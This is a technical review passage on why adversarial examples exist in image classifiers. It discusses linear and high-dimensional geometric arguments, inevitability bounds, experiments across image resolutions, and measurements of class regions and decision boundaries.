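Attackers can often use perturbations at least twice as large as the minimum needed to fool a network. In Ilyas and colleagues' tests, an attack of size 0.25 cut the ordinary network's accuracy from 95.3% to 4.5%, so a perturbation of that size or smaller was enough for at least 90.8% of the test images. An attack of size 0.5 is therefore at least twice the minimum for those images. If neural networks behaved like the linear classifiers, such an attack could transfer widely even if half of what each network had learned, measured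 by squared length, was private to that network.

The private half would also allow attacks that don't transfer. An attacker who moved an image only along the first classifier's private half could change the label that classifier assigns without affecting the second classifier's score. The same network can therefore have both shared non-robust features and adversarial examples like Nakkiran's, and two networks can differ greatly even if attacks often transfer between them.

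High input dimension lets thousands of faint differences add up to a reliable feature that networks trained on similar labelled data can all learn. It also leaves directions in which photographs hardly vary. In those directions, the starting weights and the training method determine how each network responds.

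## The same images at higher resolution

If thousands of faint changes can add up to a wrong label, an image with more pixels should be easier to attack. Pope and colleagues found that enlarging generated dog pictures hardly changed how many a network needed for training to reach a given accuracy on unaltered pictures, but they did not attack their networks. Some theorems make adversarial examples look inevitable in high dimensions, while others give ways to avoid that conclusion. One large experiment has tested attacks on the same photographs at four sizes.

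### How the linear argument depends on image size

In the gradient-sign argument of *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a change of ε per value shifts a linear classifier's score by ε × m × D, so the effect of image size depends on how m, the average magnitude of a weight, changes as D grows. One way to compare sizes is to keep the weight vector at length 1. If its direction is random, m is about √(2/(πD)), and the attack shifts the score by

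ε√(2D/π).

For ε = 4/255, this shift is 0.69 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values and 4.9 for an ImageNet image with 150,528 values. If the attacker chooses the signs at random, the typical shift is only ε, or about 0.016, for both image sizes.

Whether these shifts change the label depends on the score of the unaltered image. With a random weight vector of length 1, the typical size of that score is the root-mean-square brightness of the image, perhaps 0.5, regardless of the number of pixels. In the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), the change per value that turns a score s into −s is 2|s| divided by the sum of the weights' magnitudes. For s = 0.5, this is about 5.8 of the 255 brightness steps for the CIFAR-10 image and 0.8 for the ImageNet image.

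*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, in many standard neural networks before training, the sum of the magnitudes of the gradient's entries grows as √D, where D is the input dimension. This sum determines the effect of a small gradient-sign attack. The proof does not cover trained classifiers, because training changes the weights.

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected that the score from the unaltered image can grow too. If the weights follow a pattern that distinguishes the classes, each additional pixel adds evidence for the correct label as well as giving the attacker another value to change. They enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels a side by interpolation, added faint noise to both versions, and trained a linear classifier on each. Both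 classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling 99% of the test digits took an L2 perturbation of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. That is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so having 51 times as many pixels did not make the classifier easier to fool with a faint change.

Tanay and Griffin also showed that a linear classifier with a large input is not always vulnerable. They constructed two classes of 10,000-pixel images in which the left half is random noise and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the noise and gave every pixel on the right about the same weight. Moving an image to the boundary between the classes turned its right half grey, which a person would also find ambiguous.

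The argument is also only approximate for neural networks. Many networks divide the input space into regions and are exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its attacked version lie in different regions, and that a network crosses more boundaries along the gradient-sign direction than along a random one. The attack can still succeed because the gradient only needs to point in roughly the right direction.

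### Why a rare error can be close to every point

Another argument does not assume linearity. It relies on *concentration of measure*, a property of many high-dimensional spaces in which any region with more than a tiny share of the probability is close to almost every point.

On a sphere of radius 1, the squares of a point's D coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1/√D. Suppose a classifier's errors fill a cap at the top of the sphere that covers one millionth of its surface. The edge of this cap is 4.75 standard deviations above the equator, and most points are near the equator. The distance from a typical point to the cap is therefore about 4.75/√D, or 0.21 at 500 dimensions and 0.012 at 150,528. No other shape with the same area would keep the errors further away on average.

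In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested neural networks at telling which of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, a point is on. An attack that moves a point along its sphere cannot change the correct label, so any misclassification it finds is a real error.

Gilmer and colleagues trained their main network, which had two hidden layers of 1,000 units, on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It classified all 20 million new points correctly. But when they searched along the inner sphere with projected gradient descent, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on the same sphere were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, they found no errors, although some may have existed.

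Gilmer and colleagues proved that the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(p) / √D,

where p is the accuracy on that sphere and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. The architecture does not appear in this formula. Starting from an error rate of 1%, doubling the distance requires reducing the rate to about 1.6 in a million, at any dimension.

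They then trained 60 networks of three architectures, the largest with 29 million weights, on training sets of different sizes. In nearly all cases, the nearest errors were about as far away as they could be, given the measured error rate. The decision boundaries were therefore about as well placed as the networks' accuracy allowed, and robustness on this task could improve substantially only if the networks made fewer errors.

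### Five hundred wrong coefficients and almost no errors

One of the three architectures is simple enough to show what the rare errors look like. After a suitable rotation of the input to coordinates z₁ to z_D, it computes

α₁z₁² + … + α_D z_D²

and assigns the point to the inner sphere if the sum is below 1. The classifier is perfect if every α is between 1/1.3², or 0.59, and 1. With unlimited training data, Gilmer and colleagues obtained such a classifier. With a million training points, well over half of the 500 coefficients were outside this range, yet the network made no errors on 20 million test points.

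Suppose half the coefficients are 1.2 and the other half are 0.4, so all of them are wrong. A typical point on the inner sphere has half its squared length in each group of coordinates, which gives a sum of 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 and the correct label. On the outer sphere, the typical sum is 1.69 × 0.8 = 1.35, which also gives the correct label. In 500 dimensions, random points are so close to an even split that fewer than one in a trillion gets the wrong label. In 20 dimensions, the same coefficients would mislabel about 5% of points on the inner sphere.

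An attacker only has to shift the split. When the first group has three quarters of the squared length, the sum is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, and the point is on the boundary. The attacker can get there by rotating the point 15 degrees, which moves it a distance of 0.26, in either 20 or 500 dimensions. The higher dimension makes the fault almost impossible to notice in an ordinary test, but it does not make this classifier easier to attack.

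This is underdetermination in a neural network. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the range of coefficients that preserve accuracy grows dramatically with the input dimension. Minimizing the training loss does not reliably remove adversarial examples either. When the researchers started the network from a perfect set of coefficients, further training lowered the average loss, but adversarial examples reappeared within 1,000 steps.

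Concentration can also help a classifier. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that separates the two spheres almost perfectly, even under attack, with a modest amount of data. In high dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart. Two points on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart, and points on different spheres are about 1.64 apart. Linking all points closer than a threshold slightly above 1.41 connects the inner sphere into one group and leaves the outer points isolated. A robust rule therefore exists for this task, and standard networks are vulnerable because they do not learn one.

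The spheres are also a poor model of photographs, since they vary equally in every direction. Gilmer and colleagues checked this with MNIST digits, which vary mostly along a few directions. They constructed a hypothetical error region that contained 1% of the digits but was an average L2 distance of 6.59 away from them. A real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. The geometry of the digits allows far greater robustness at a similar error rate, so it cannot explain why this network's errors were so close.

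### A bound that depends on how spread out the images are

A classifier without any errors can still have adversarial examples if its classes are close together. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved when this must happen for images in the unit cube, whose D values each lie between 0 and 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, and let U be the highest probability density that the class reaches anywhere. A random image from the class is then either misclassified already or within L2 distance ε of an image with another label, with probability at least

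1 − U × exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

The proof starts with the part of the cube outside the class's region, which fills at least half of the volume. Expanding any set that large by ε covers all but at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the cube. Only images in the uncovered part are safe from attack, and a class with density at most U has at most U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of its probability there.

At ε = 2, the safe volume is less than one part in 3.5 million, whatever the number of dimensions. But a perturbation with an L2 size of 2, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by about nine brightness steps in CIFAR-10 and only 1.3 in ImageNet. If images were spread evenly through the cube, U would be 1, and nearly every large image would have an adversarial perturbation too faint to see.

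The result changes if a class occupies only a small part of the cube. Suppose the images of a class fill a box whose sides are 0.9 long instead of 1. In 150,528 dimensions, the volume of the box is about 10^−6,888, so U is about 10^6,888. The bound then gives no information until ε reaches about 71, which is an average change of 47 brightness steps per value. Narrowing the class slightly in every direction therefore removes the guarantee of faint adversarial examples.

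Shafahi and colleagues used enlarged digits to separate the effect of dimension from that of the distribution. They replaced every pixel of an MNIST image with a b-by-b block of identical pixels, which multiplies the L2 distance between any two images by b. They proved that every classifier of the original digits is vulnerable to attacks of size ε with at least a given probability if and only if every classifier of the enlarged digits is vulnerable to attacks of size bε with at least the same probability. One direction holds because a classifier for large digits can average each block and pass the result to a robust classifier for small ones, and averaging shrinks any perturbation by a factor of at least b. Resolution alone therefore adds no fundamental vulnerability, since a perturbation of size bε spread over b² times as many pixels makes the same change per pixel.

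Real networks followed this prediction only after adversarial training. The attack size needed to fool them then doubled when the images grew from 28 to 56 pixels a side, and doubled again when they grew to 112. With ordinary training, the networks became much easier to fool as the images grew. Shafahi and colleagues attributed this to the training process, because the theorem rules out a fundamental cause.

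The reason could be free directions, meaning directions along which no training image varies. When each pixel becomes a 2-by-2 block of copies, three quarters of the directions in the image space are differences between copies. These directions are all free, so ordinary training can leave random weights along them. Tanay and Griffin used a type of linear classifier that penalises large weights, which may be why enlarging the digits did not weaken it.

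Shafahi and colleagues also compared MNIST digits of 56 by 56 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs. The inputs are similar in size (3,136 and 3,072 values) and both datasets have ten classes, but the CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable with either kind of training. Neighbouring pixels are less strongly correlated in CIFAR-10, so its classes are more spread out and U is probably lower. The complexity of the images therefore explains the difference in vulnerability better than the number of pixels does.

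### When a robust classifier can exist

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, approached the problem from the other side and asked what a distribution must look like for a robust classifier to exist. They scale images to fit in a ball of radius 1. If a classifier has an error of at most δ under attacks of L2 size ε, at least one class must have at least 1 − δ of its probability in a set of volume at most

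C × exp(−Dε),

where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class.

Images safe from attack must be at least ε inside the region's boundary, and almost all the volume of a high-dimensional region is near its boundary. Reducing the radius of a D-dimensional ball from 1 to 0.99 leaves 0.99^D of its volume, which is about 10^−13 at 3,072 dimensions and 10^−657 at 150,528. A class can be robustly classified only if nearly all its images fit into the tiny volume that remains.

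Two classes could occupy the same small region, so small volume is not enough to guarantee that a robust classifier exists. Pal and colleagues also require the classes to be separated. Their theorem assumes that each class has at least 1 − δ of its probability in its own set, and at most γ within 2ε of the other classes' sets. A classifier then exists whose error under attack is at most δ + γ. It labels everything within ε of a class's set as that class, except where these regions overlap. The theorem does not provide a way to find the sets from a finite sample, and the number of images needed to find them can grow with the dimension.

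Pal and colleagues take people's ability to classify photographs as evidence that a classifier can do so robustly, which would mean that natural images are concentrated in this sense. Their result does not contradict Shafahi and colleagues' bound, which applies to classes that are spread out.

### The same photographs at four sizes

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, examined both the volumes and the attacks on real images. (They also corrected an exponent in Shafahi and colleagues' published bound, and the formula above includes the correction.) Enlarged digits contain no more detail than the originals, so the team instead began with high-resolution pictures and shrank them to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, or from 12,288 to 480,000 values. They used three datasets:

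- VegSeed, with 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed.
- Food-30, with 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB, with 17,411 artificial images that the classifier must assign to one of ten image generators.

To estimate the volume of a class, the team drew the smallest box around its images, with sides along the directions in which the images vary independently. They reported λ, the negative logarithm of the volume, divided by D, so the typical side of the box is e^(−λ). As the images grew from 32 to 96 pixels a side, the average λ rose from 0.80 to 2.91 for seeds, from 0.82 to 2.27 for food and from 1.28 to 2.70 for generated images. For seeds, the typical side fell from 0.45 to 0.05.

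With these volumes, the inevitability bound gives no information unless the mean squared change per value exceeds about λ/π. At λ = 0.80, that is an average change of half the full brightness range. The attacks in the study succeeded with changes of a few brightness steps or less, which are too small for the bound to be useful.

The growth of λ with resolution is less certain. A 96-by-96 image has 27,648 values, so the team needed more than that many images per class. They produced at least 30,000 by rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. When a sample has barely more images than dimensions, the data appear much narrower in some directions than they are. For independent Gaussian samples, this effect would account for about 0.4 of the increase of 2.1 for seeds. But 100 altered copies of one photograph are not independent, so the error could be larger. The team describes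 the copies as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of the class.

For the attacks, the team trained four architectures: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50, and a fixed CLIP image encoder with a small trainable classifier on top. They trained each in four ways: with no defence, with adversarial training, with JPEG compression of the input, and with a denoiser in front of the network. Across three datasets and four resolutions, this made 192 networks, each trained at only one resolution.

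The attack used projected gradient descent with almost no limit on the total change. It stopped at the first wrong label, which gave an estimate of the smallest distortion that makes the network misclassify each image. The team then reported the mean squared change per value at which the attack had succeeded on 90% of the correctly classified images.

On Food-30, this figure fell with every increase in resolution for all 16 combinations of architecture and defence. From 64 to 400 pixels, the figure for the most robust network at each resolution fell by a factor of 15 for seeds, about 6 for food and more than 20 for generated images. Adversarial training produced the most robust network in every case but one.

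High-resolution networks were typically more accurate on unaltered images than low-resolution ones. Under very faint attacks, they could therefore still label more images correctly, even though each of their correct answers was easier to overturn.

### Easier by which measure?

The same mean squared change per value produces a larger total distortion in a larger image, because the image has more values. Multiplying the mean squared change by the number of values and taking the square root gives the total L2 distortion, which the theorems use. The table shows the total L2 distortion and the change per value for the most robust network at each resolution. The change per value is the root mean square, in brightness steps out of 255.

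| Dataset and measure | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, change per value | 6.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| VegSeed, total distortion | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Food-30, change per value | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Food-30, total distortion | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB, change per value | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| ResynthDB, total distortion | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

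The change per value falls in every row, but the total distortion an attacker needs is higher at 400 pixels than at 64 for all three datasets. The total for seeds drops between 64 and 128 pixels because the most robust network was EfficientNet at 64 pixels and ResNet-50 at the other sizes. For ResNet-50 with adversarial training, the total rises at every step, from 1.7 to 4.6.

Going from 64 to 400 pixels reduced the change per value by a factor of 3.9 for seeds, 2.4 for food and 4.7 for generated images. These results fall between two predictions. If larger photographs behaved like enlarged digits, the change per value would stay the same and the total would grow in proportion to √D, which is 6.25 times larger at 400 pixels. The change per value would instead fall by a factor of 6.25, leaving the total the same, if networks behaved like linear classifiers with random weights.

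Change per value is probably closer to what a person notices when both pictures fill the same area of a screen. By that standard, the high-resolution networks are easier to fool without anyone noticing. Total distortion is the right measure for testing the claim that images get closer to the decision boundary as dimension grows. The total distortion measured for seeds and food does not support that claim.

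Some networks became easier to fool by both measures. With adversarial training, the total distortion on ResynthDB fell from 0.93 to 0.32 for MobileNet and from 0.80 to 0.32 for ResNet-50. It also fell for both architectures without a defence. A comparison of only the most robust network at each resolution misses this decline, because other networks were the most robust at the larger sizes. Identifying an image generator probably depends on faint traces in the fine detail, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that higher dimension may do more harm when a classifier relies on weak cues.

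The study also measured targeted attacks, which have to produce one particular wrong label. In the cube, the extra distance needed to reach a region that fills one thousandth of the volume is at most about 1.5, whatever the dimension. The team proved from this that the extra distance a targeted attack needs, relative to the distance for an untargeted one, vanishes as D grows, but the proof again assumes classes that are spread out. In the experiments, the mean squared change for a targeted attack on seeds was 3.8 times that of an untargeted one at 64 pixels and 2.3 times at 400. For food, the ratio fell from 3.6 to 2.6, while for generated images it fell and then rose again to 3.9. The extra total distance also changed with resolution, rising for food from about 1.7 to 3.2.

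### Geometry, data or network

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the fall in distortion per value comes from high-dimensional geometry, the photographs or the networks. Geometry alone is the weakest explanation, because the inevitability bound is uninformative for classes this small and enlarging an image adds no fundamental vulnerability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an overview of deep learning theory, likewise presents the sphere results as a warning and suggests that they probably don't explain practical adversarial examples by themselves.

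The photographs could contribute because a larger version contains detail that shrinking removes. Fine detail can help identify the class but is easy for an attacker to overwrite, as the generated images suggest. The CLIP networks resize every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so the encoder always receives 150,528 values. On Food-30 without a defence, the mean squared change needed still fell by a factor of 6.5, which suggests that something other than the network's input size plays a role. A sharper original gives the encoder more detail, but it may also give the attacker finer control over what the encoder receives.

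Training could contribute through directions in which photographs hardly vary, and there are probably more of these at higher resolution. Tanay and Griffin found that a linear classifier's boundary can tilt along such directions and pass very close to the images. They also found that a strong enough penalty on large weights prevents the worst cases.

The adversarial training in the 2026 study may also have become weaker as the images grew. It allowed at most 200 attack steps with a step size of 0.01. If each step had an L2 length of 0.01, as is usual for this attack, the total change could not exceed 2 at any resolution. That is 4.6 brightness steps per value at 64 pixels but only 0.7 at 400. This could exaggerate the trend for adversarially trained networks, but the distortion per value also fell for networks without a defence, which this limit does not affect.

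To separate some of these causes, one could enlarge the 64-pixel photographs to 400 pixels by interpolation and train the same networks on them. This would increase the number of values without adding detail, so if the distortion per value still fell, the cause would have to be the networks or their training, as it was for the enlarged digits.

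## How much of the input space a network assigns to each class

The attacks on photographs at four sizes stopped at the first wrong label, so they measured only the distance to the nearest error. Salvatore and colleagues also studied inputs that look nothing like photographs, and estimated the dimension of the region of inputs that a network assigns to each class. They hypothesize that these regions extend in almost every direction, so some part of the "cat" region lies close to any image, and that this is why adversarial examples exist.

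### Turning noise into a confident cat

If a network gives input x the probability p(c | x) of belonging to class c, the *perceptual manifold* of that class is the set of all x in the unit cube with

p(c | x) > p₀.

Salvatore and colleagues set the threshold p₀ at 0.9 for CIFAR-10 and 0.8 for ImageNet. The set includes every input that passes the threshold, whether or not a person would see a cat in it.

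To sample the set, the team started from an image of static, with each value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They repeatedly moved the image a small step along the gradient of log p(c | x) and reset any value that had left the range, until p(c | x) passed the threshold. They collected a million samples for a class and estimated their dimension with the participation ratio and the two-nearest-neighbour method.

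| Network | Input values | Participation ratio | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | at least 412 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 150,528 | over 130,000 | not measured |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

The participation ratio for photographs of a single class is only 10 to 20.

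CLIP has no fixed classes, so its region for a phrase contained all images whose similarity to the phrase was at least 0.6, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The meaningless prompt "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" had a region with about as many dimensions as "a photo of a bedroom", and samples from both looked like static. But photographs usually score only about 0.3 against a vague description that fits them, so a typical bedroom photograph would fall outside the bedroom region.

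### Why more dimensions can mean less distance

Salvatore and colleagues used a simple model to relate the dimension of a class region to its expected distance from a random image. The model treats the region as a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions and a random centre. The squared difference between the image and the centre averages 1/6 along each axis, as it does for any two random points in the cube. The ellipsoid has no width in the D − d directions perpendicular to it, so these directions contribute their full average, (D − d)/6, to the squared distance.

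In the other d directions, the squared difference adds up to about d/6, but only the part that reaches beyond the ellipsoid's surface counts. If R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii, the total is

E[distance²] ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

For a CIFAR-10 image, the first term falls from 509 at d = 20 to 2 at d = 3,060. If the ellipsoid is wide enough for the second term to vanish, the squared distance at d = 3,060 is 2, which is an average change of 6.5 brightness steps per value, compared with the usual attack limit of 8.

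The team also simulated ellipsoids with radii between 6 and 30. The squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for those with all 3,072 dimensions. At full dimension the first term is zero, so the remaining distance depends entirely on the ellipsoid's size. A squared distance of 50 amounts to about 33 brightness steps per value, four times the usual limit. A ball of radius 1 with all 3,072 dimensions would be at a squared distance of about 468, almost as far away as a low-dimensional region. A high-dimensional region is therefore close to every image only if it is also wide.

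### Eighteen networks compared

The hypothesis predicts that more robust networks have class regions with fewer dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, with robust accuracies from 0% to more than 70%. The participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, but it was still about 250 for the most robust networks. The squared distance between the starting noise and the finished sample rose from nearly zero to about 600. ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

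Starting from photographs of other classes instead of noise gave slightly shorter distances. The two sets of distances were strongly correlated across networks, so the finding about distance also applies to photographs.

Samples from four of the networks show how the contents of the regions change:

| Robust accuracy | Participation ratio | What the samples look like |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 3,060 | Noise |
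| 43% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | Unrecognisable in every class |
| 60% | 289 (horse), 307 (dog) | Recognisable in these two classes |
| 71% | 80 (deer), 133 (dog), 140 (horse) | Recognisable in these three classes |

Recognisable samples appeared only in the classes with the lowest participation ratios. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks probably cannot become fully robust until their class regions have about as few dimensions as natural images. The network with 43% robust accuracy fits this conclusion poorly, because its region for frogs has almost the maximum participation ratio.

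### The dimension of the starting noise

The sampling method may have determined much of the result. Uniform noise has a variance of 1/12, or 0.083, in every direction, so its true participation ratio is D. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change, the finished sample is still almost entirely the initial noise. The samples from non-robust networks fit this description, since the variances along their principal directions cluster around 0.1 and they have about equal power at all spatial frequencies, as white noise does.

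The number of samples also matters. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that the participation ratio is highly biased in small samples. For N samples of white noise it comes out at about

ND / (N + D).

With a million samples, this is 3,063 at D = 3,072 and about 130,800 at D = 150,528, almost exactly the values for the two networks with ordinary training. The value for full-size CLIP is slightly higher and matches white noise with about 1.3 million samples. A similar calculation for the two-nearest-neighbour method gives roughly 440 and 3,200 for pure noise, slightly below the measured 500 and 3,450. The estimates for a class region are therefore hardly distinguishable from those for the noise that the search started with.

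The result shows that a network with ordinary training will confidently assign almost any image of static to any class after a slight change to the image. The high estimated dimension is not separate evidence for this, because the method itself produces some of the correlation between dimension and distance. When the search moves images only slightly, the distance is short and the samples keep the high dimension of the static they started from. Starting from plain-coloured images, which vary in only three ways, could give a much lower estimate for the same network.

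The low values for robust networks are also hard to interpret. A search could keep all of each sample's starting noise and add a pattern that varies in ten directions, with a variance of 10 in each. The samples would still vary in all 3,072 directions, but their participation ratio would drop to 122. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which a component with equal variance in every direction raises the ratio towards the full dimension. The ratio of 250 may therefore mean that robust networks impose a strong common pattern on the samples, without removing many dimensions from the region.

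Some estimates were still rising at a million samples. On CIFAR-10, the participation ratio levelled off, but the two-nearest-neighbour estimate kept rising with the logarithm of the sample size. The networks ranked the same at every sample size, which supports the trend but not the absolute numbers. For the ResNet-50 with ordinary training, even the participation ratio was still rising. If its region had only 130,000 dimensions, the first term of the distance formula would be about 3,400, or 38 brightness steps per value, far more than attacks on such networks need.

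### Dimension, volume and robustness

Strictly speaking, every perceptual manifold that contains an image has D dimensions. A network's probabilities change continuously with the input, so if an image passes the threshold, all images close enough to it in any direction pass too. The same is true of people, who would still recognise a cat after a faint enough change to any combination of pixels. Salvatore and colleagues compared a network's whole region with a sample of photographs, which are only a small part of the images people would accept as a cat.

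Robust networks typically assign a probability of only 0.6 to 0.7 to the correct class on CIFAR-10 test images that they classify correctly. At a threshold of 0.9, many of these images are therefore outside the network's perceptual manifold.

A region can also have high dimension and be close to nearly every point without having much volume. For example, a slab one millionth of a unit thick through the middle of the cube has full dimension and is within a distance of 1 of nearly every point, but it contains only about a millionth of the volume. The ten class regions cannot overlap, because no input can have a probability above 0.9 for two classes. On average, each therefore occupies at most a tenth of the cube, although Salvatore and colleagues describe a region with a participation ratio of 3,060 as filling nearly all of image space.

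The comparison of 18 networks cannot show that lower dimension causes robustness, because adversarial training could change both. A linear classifier with two classes shows that dimension and robustness can vary separately. It reaches 90% confidence when its score is above log 9, or about 2.2, and the inputs with such scores form a region with all D dimensions. An image with a score of zero is 0.22 away from that region if the weight vector has length 10, and 22 away if it has length 0.1, so shrinking the weights makes confident errors more distant without changing the region's dimension.

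Robust accuracy also depends only on how a network classifies images near test photographs, so a network could in principle resist every attack on a photograph and still confidently label all static "cat". Researchers could test the causal claim by training networks to reject noise-like inputs, without adversarial training on photographs, and measuring whether robust accuracy rises.

### Counting regions with a shared attack

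Stanislav Fort, one of Salvatore's co-authors, had earlier tried to count the separate class regions around a single image. In *Multi-attacks*, Fort (2023) searched for one perturbation that, when added to many images, would make the network assign each its own randomly chosen label. The search used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each value, to lower the average loss over all the images. With a ResNet-50 trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, it succeeded on every image in batches of up to about 160, though the perturbations exceeded the usual limit of 8/255 per value. Images of random noise were about as easy to attack as photographs.

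Fort's estimate assumes that each image has N regions within reach and that the regions around different images are unrelated. A perturbation that takes every image into some region then gives one image its chosen label with probability 1/C, where C is the number of classes, and gives all n images their chosen labels with probability C^(−n). To find a perturbation that works, the attacker needs about

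N ≈ C^n

regions around each image. With C = 1,000 and n = 160, that is 10^480.

The experiment's result could occur with far fewer regions. Suppose that changing one pixel affects only the label of image A, and changing another affects only the label of image B. A single perturbation applied to both images can then produce any of the four combinations of labels, although each image has only two regions nearby. Similarly, 160 images that respond to 160 different directions could produce all 10^480 combinations with only 1,000 regions around each image. An input with 150,528 values has more than enough dimensions for 160 such directions. Fort's experiment is evidence that a network responds to different directions around different images, but the region count assumes that the regions are randomly arranged.

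Fort also trained ten small networks on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights, averaged the outputs of some or all of them, and attacked the average. The more networks he included, the fewer images he could get reclassified with a single perturbation. Averaging would have made no difference if all the networks divided the input space identically. In another of his comparisons, a ResNet-50 trained on randomly shuffled labels was easier to attack than one trained on the real labels, so training on meaningful labels seems to give the space around the images some order.

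### A boundary that follows the photographs

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed a different geometry. In their three-dimensional illustration, all photographs lie on a flat sheet halfway up a cube, and a network has to separate cats from guacamole. According to the model, the decision boundary runs almost parallel to the sheet and very close to it, rather than forming a vertical wall through it. Shallow dimples take the boundary just below the cats and just above the guacamole. An attacker can therefore move a cat photograph across the boundary with a tiny vertical change, even though the nearest real photograph of guacamole is far away along the sheet.

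Their explanation is that training pushes the boundary towards misclassified images, whichever side of them it starts on. The network can then fit neighbouring images of different classes without bending the boundary sharply, because its output changes steeply across the sheet. In a later version of the work, Shamir and colleagues divide training into a fast phase, in which the boundary approaches the sheet, and a slow phase, in which the dimples form. They observed both phases in small networks with two or three inputs. For a CIFAR-10 network, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few passes through the data and then stopped falling.

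The model predicts that adversarial perturbations are nearly perpendicular to the set of natural images. On artificial data with 128 intrinsic dimensions and 3,072 input values, the perturbations were 18 or 33 times as long as their component along the data, depending on how the data curved. A random direction would give a ratio of about 4.9. When the data were flat, the ratio was 1, because using the other directions would not have helped the network.

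For photographs and digits, the team approximated the image manifold with an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They then ran attacks that could move only along this manifold or only perpendicular to it. The last two columns of the table give the distance these attacks needed, as a multiple of the distance for an unrestricted attack.

| Dataset | Ratio for a random direction | Ratio for an attack | Attack along the manifold | Attack perpendicular to it |
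|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 | 1.01 |
| ImageNet | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 1.02 |

Only the CIFAR-10 perturbations were more perpendicular than a random direction. The distances are also close to what a flat boundary at a random angle would give. On CIFAR-10, the distance to such a boundary would be 4.9 times the shortest distance when moving along the manifold, and 1.02 times when moving perpendicular to it. These results support the weaker claim that most of an adversarial perturbation lies outside the directions in which photographs vary. They are poor evidence that the boundary runs parallel to the image manifold, because in high dimensions almost any direction is nearly perpendicular to a low-dimensional set.

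The model also conflicts with Salvatore and colleagues' results on adversarial training. In the later version, Shamir and colleagues argue that adversarial training mainly deepens the dimples and has little effect on the boundary as a whole. But Salvatore and colleagues found that the distance from random noise to a confident label was much greater for robust networks. Since noise is far from any photograph, adversarial training seems to change a network's behaviour across a much larger part of the input space than the model suggests.

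### Fifty directions around a photograph

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the boundary starting from photographs rather than noise. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then repeatedly for the shortest one perpendicular to all those already found, until they had about 50 directions. They then measured the distance to the boundary along random mixtures of these directions.

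The distance grew slowly and smoothly as the search added directions. For a network with ordinary training, the perturbations were still hard to see after 50 directions. For an adversarially trained network, they became visible at about the twentieth direction. If the boundaries had been flat, the search would have found at most nine directions, one for each wrong class, because any direction perpendicular to those nine would run parallel to every boundary and never cross one. The boundary therefore has to curve to stay close in so many directions.

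These measurements support the idea that misclassified images surround a photograph in many directions, but they cover only fifty directions, fewer than 2% of the 3,072 available. Paiton and colleagues also left out mixtures that reached the boundary only outside the permitted range of pixel values. For the network with ordinary training, this excluded up to 60% of the mixtures and probably made the average distance look shorter.

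### Where the training data leave networks free

The training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did, and Paiton and colleagues obtained consistent results with different random seeds. But two networks' boundaries can have similar distances and curvature and still be in different places. The dimension of class regions has the same limitation, since two networks could both have "cat" regions with a participation ratio of 3,060 and disagree about every image of static.

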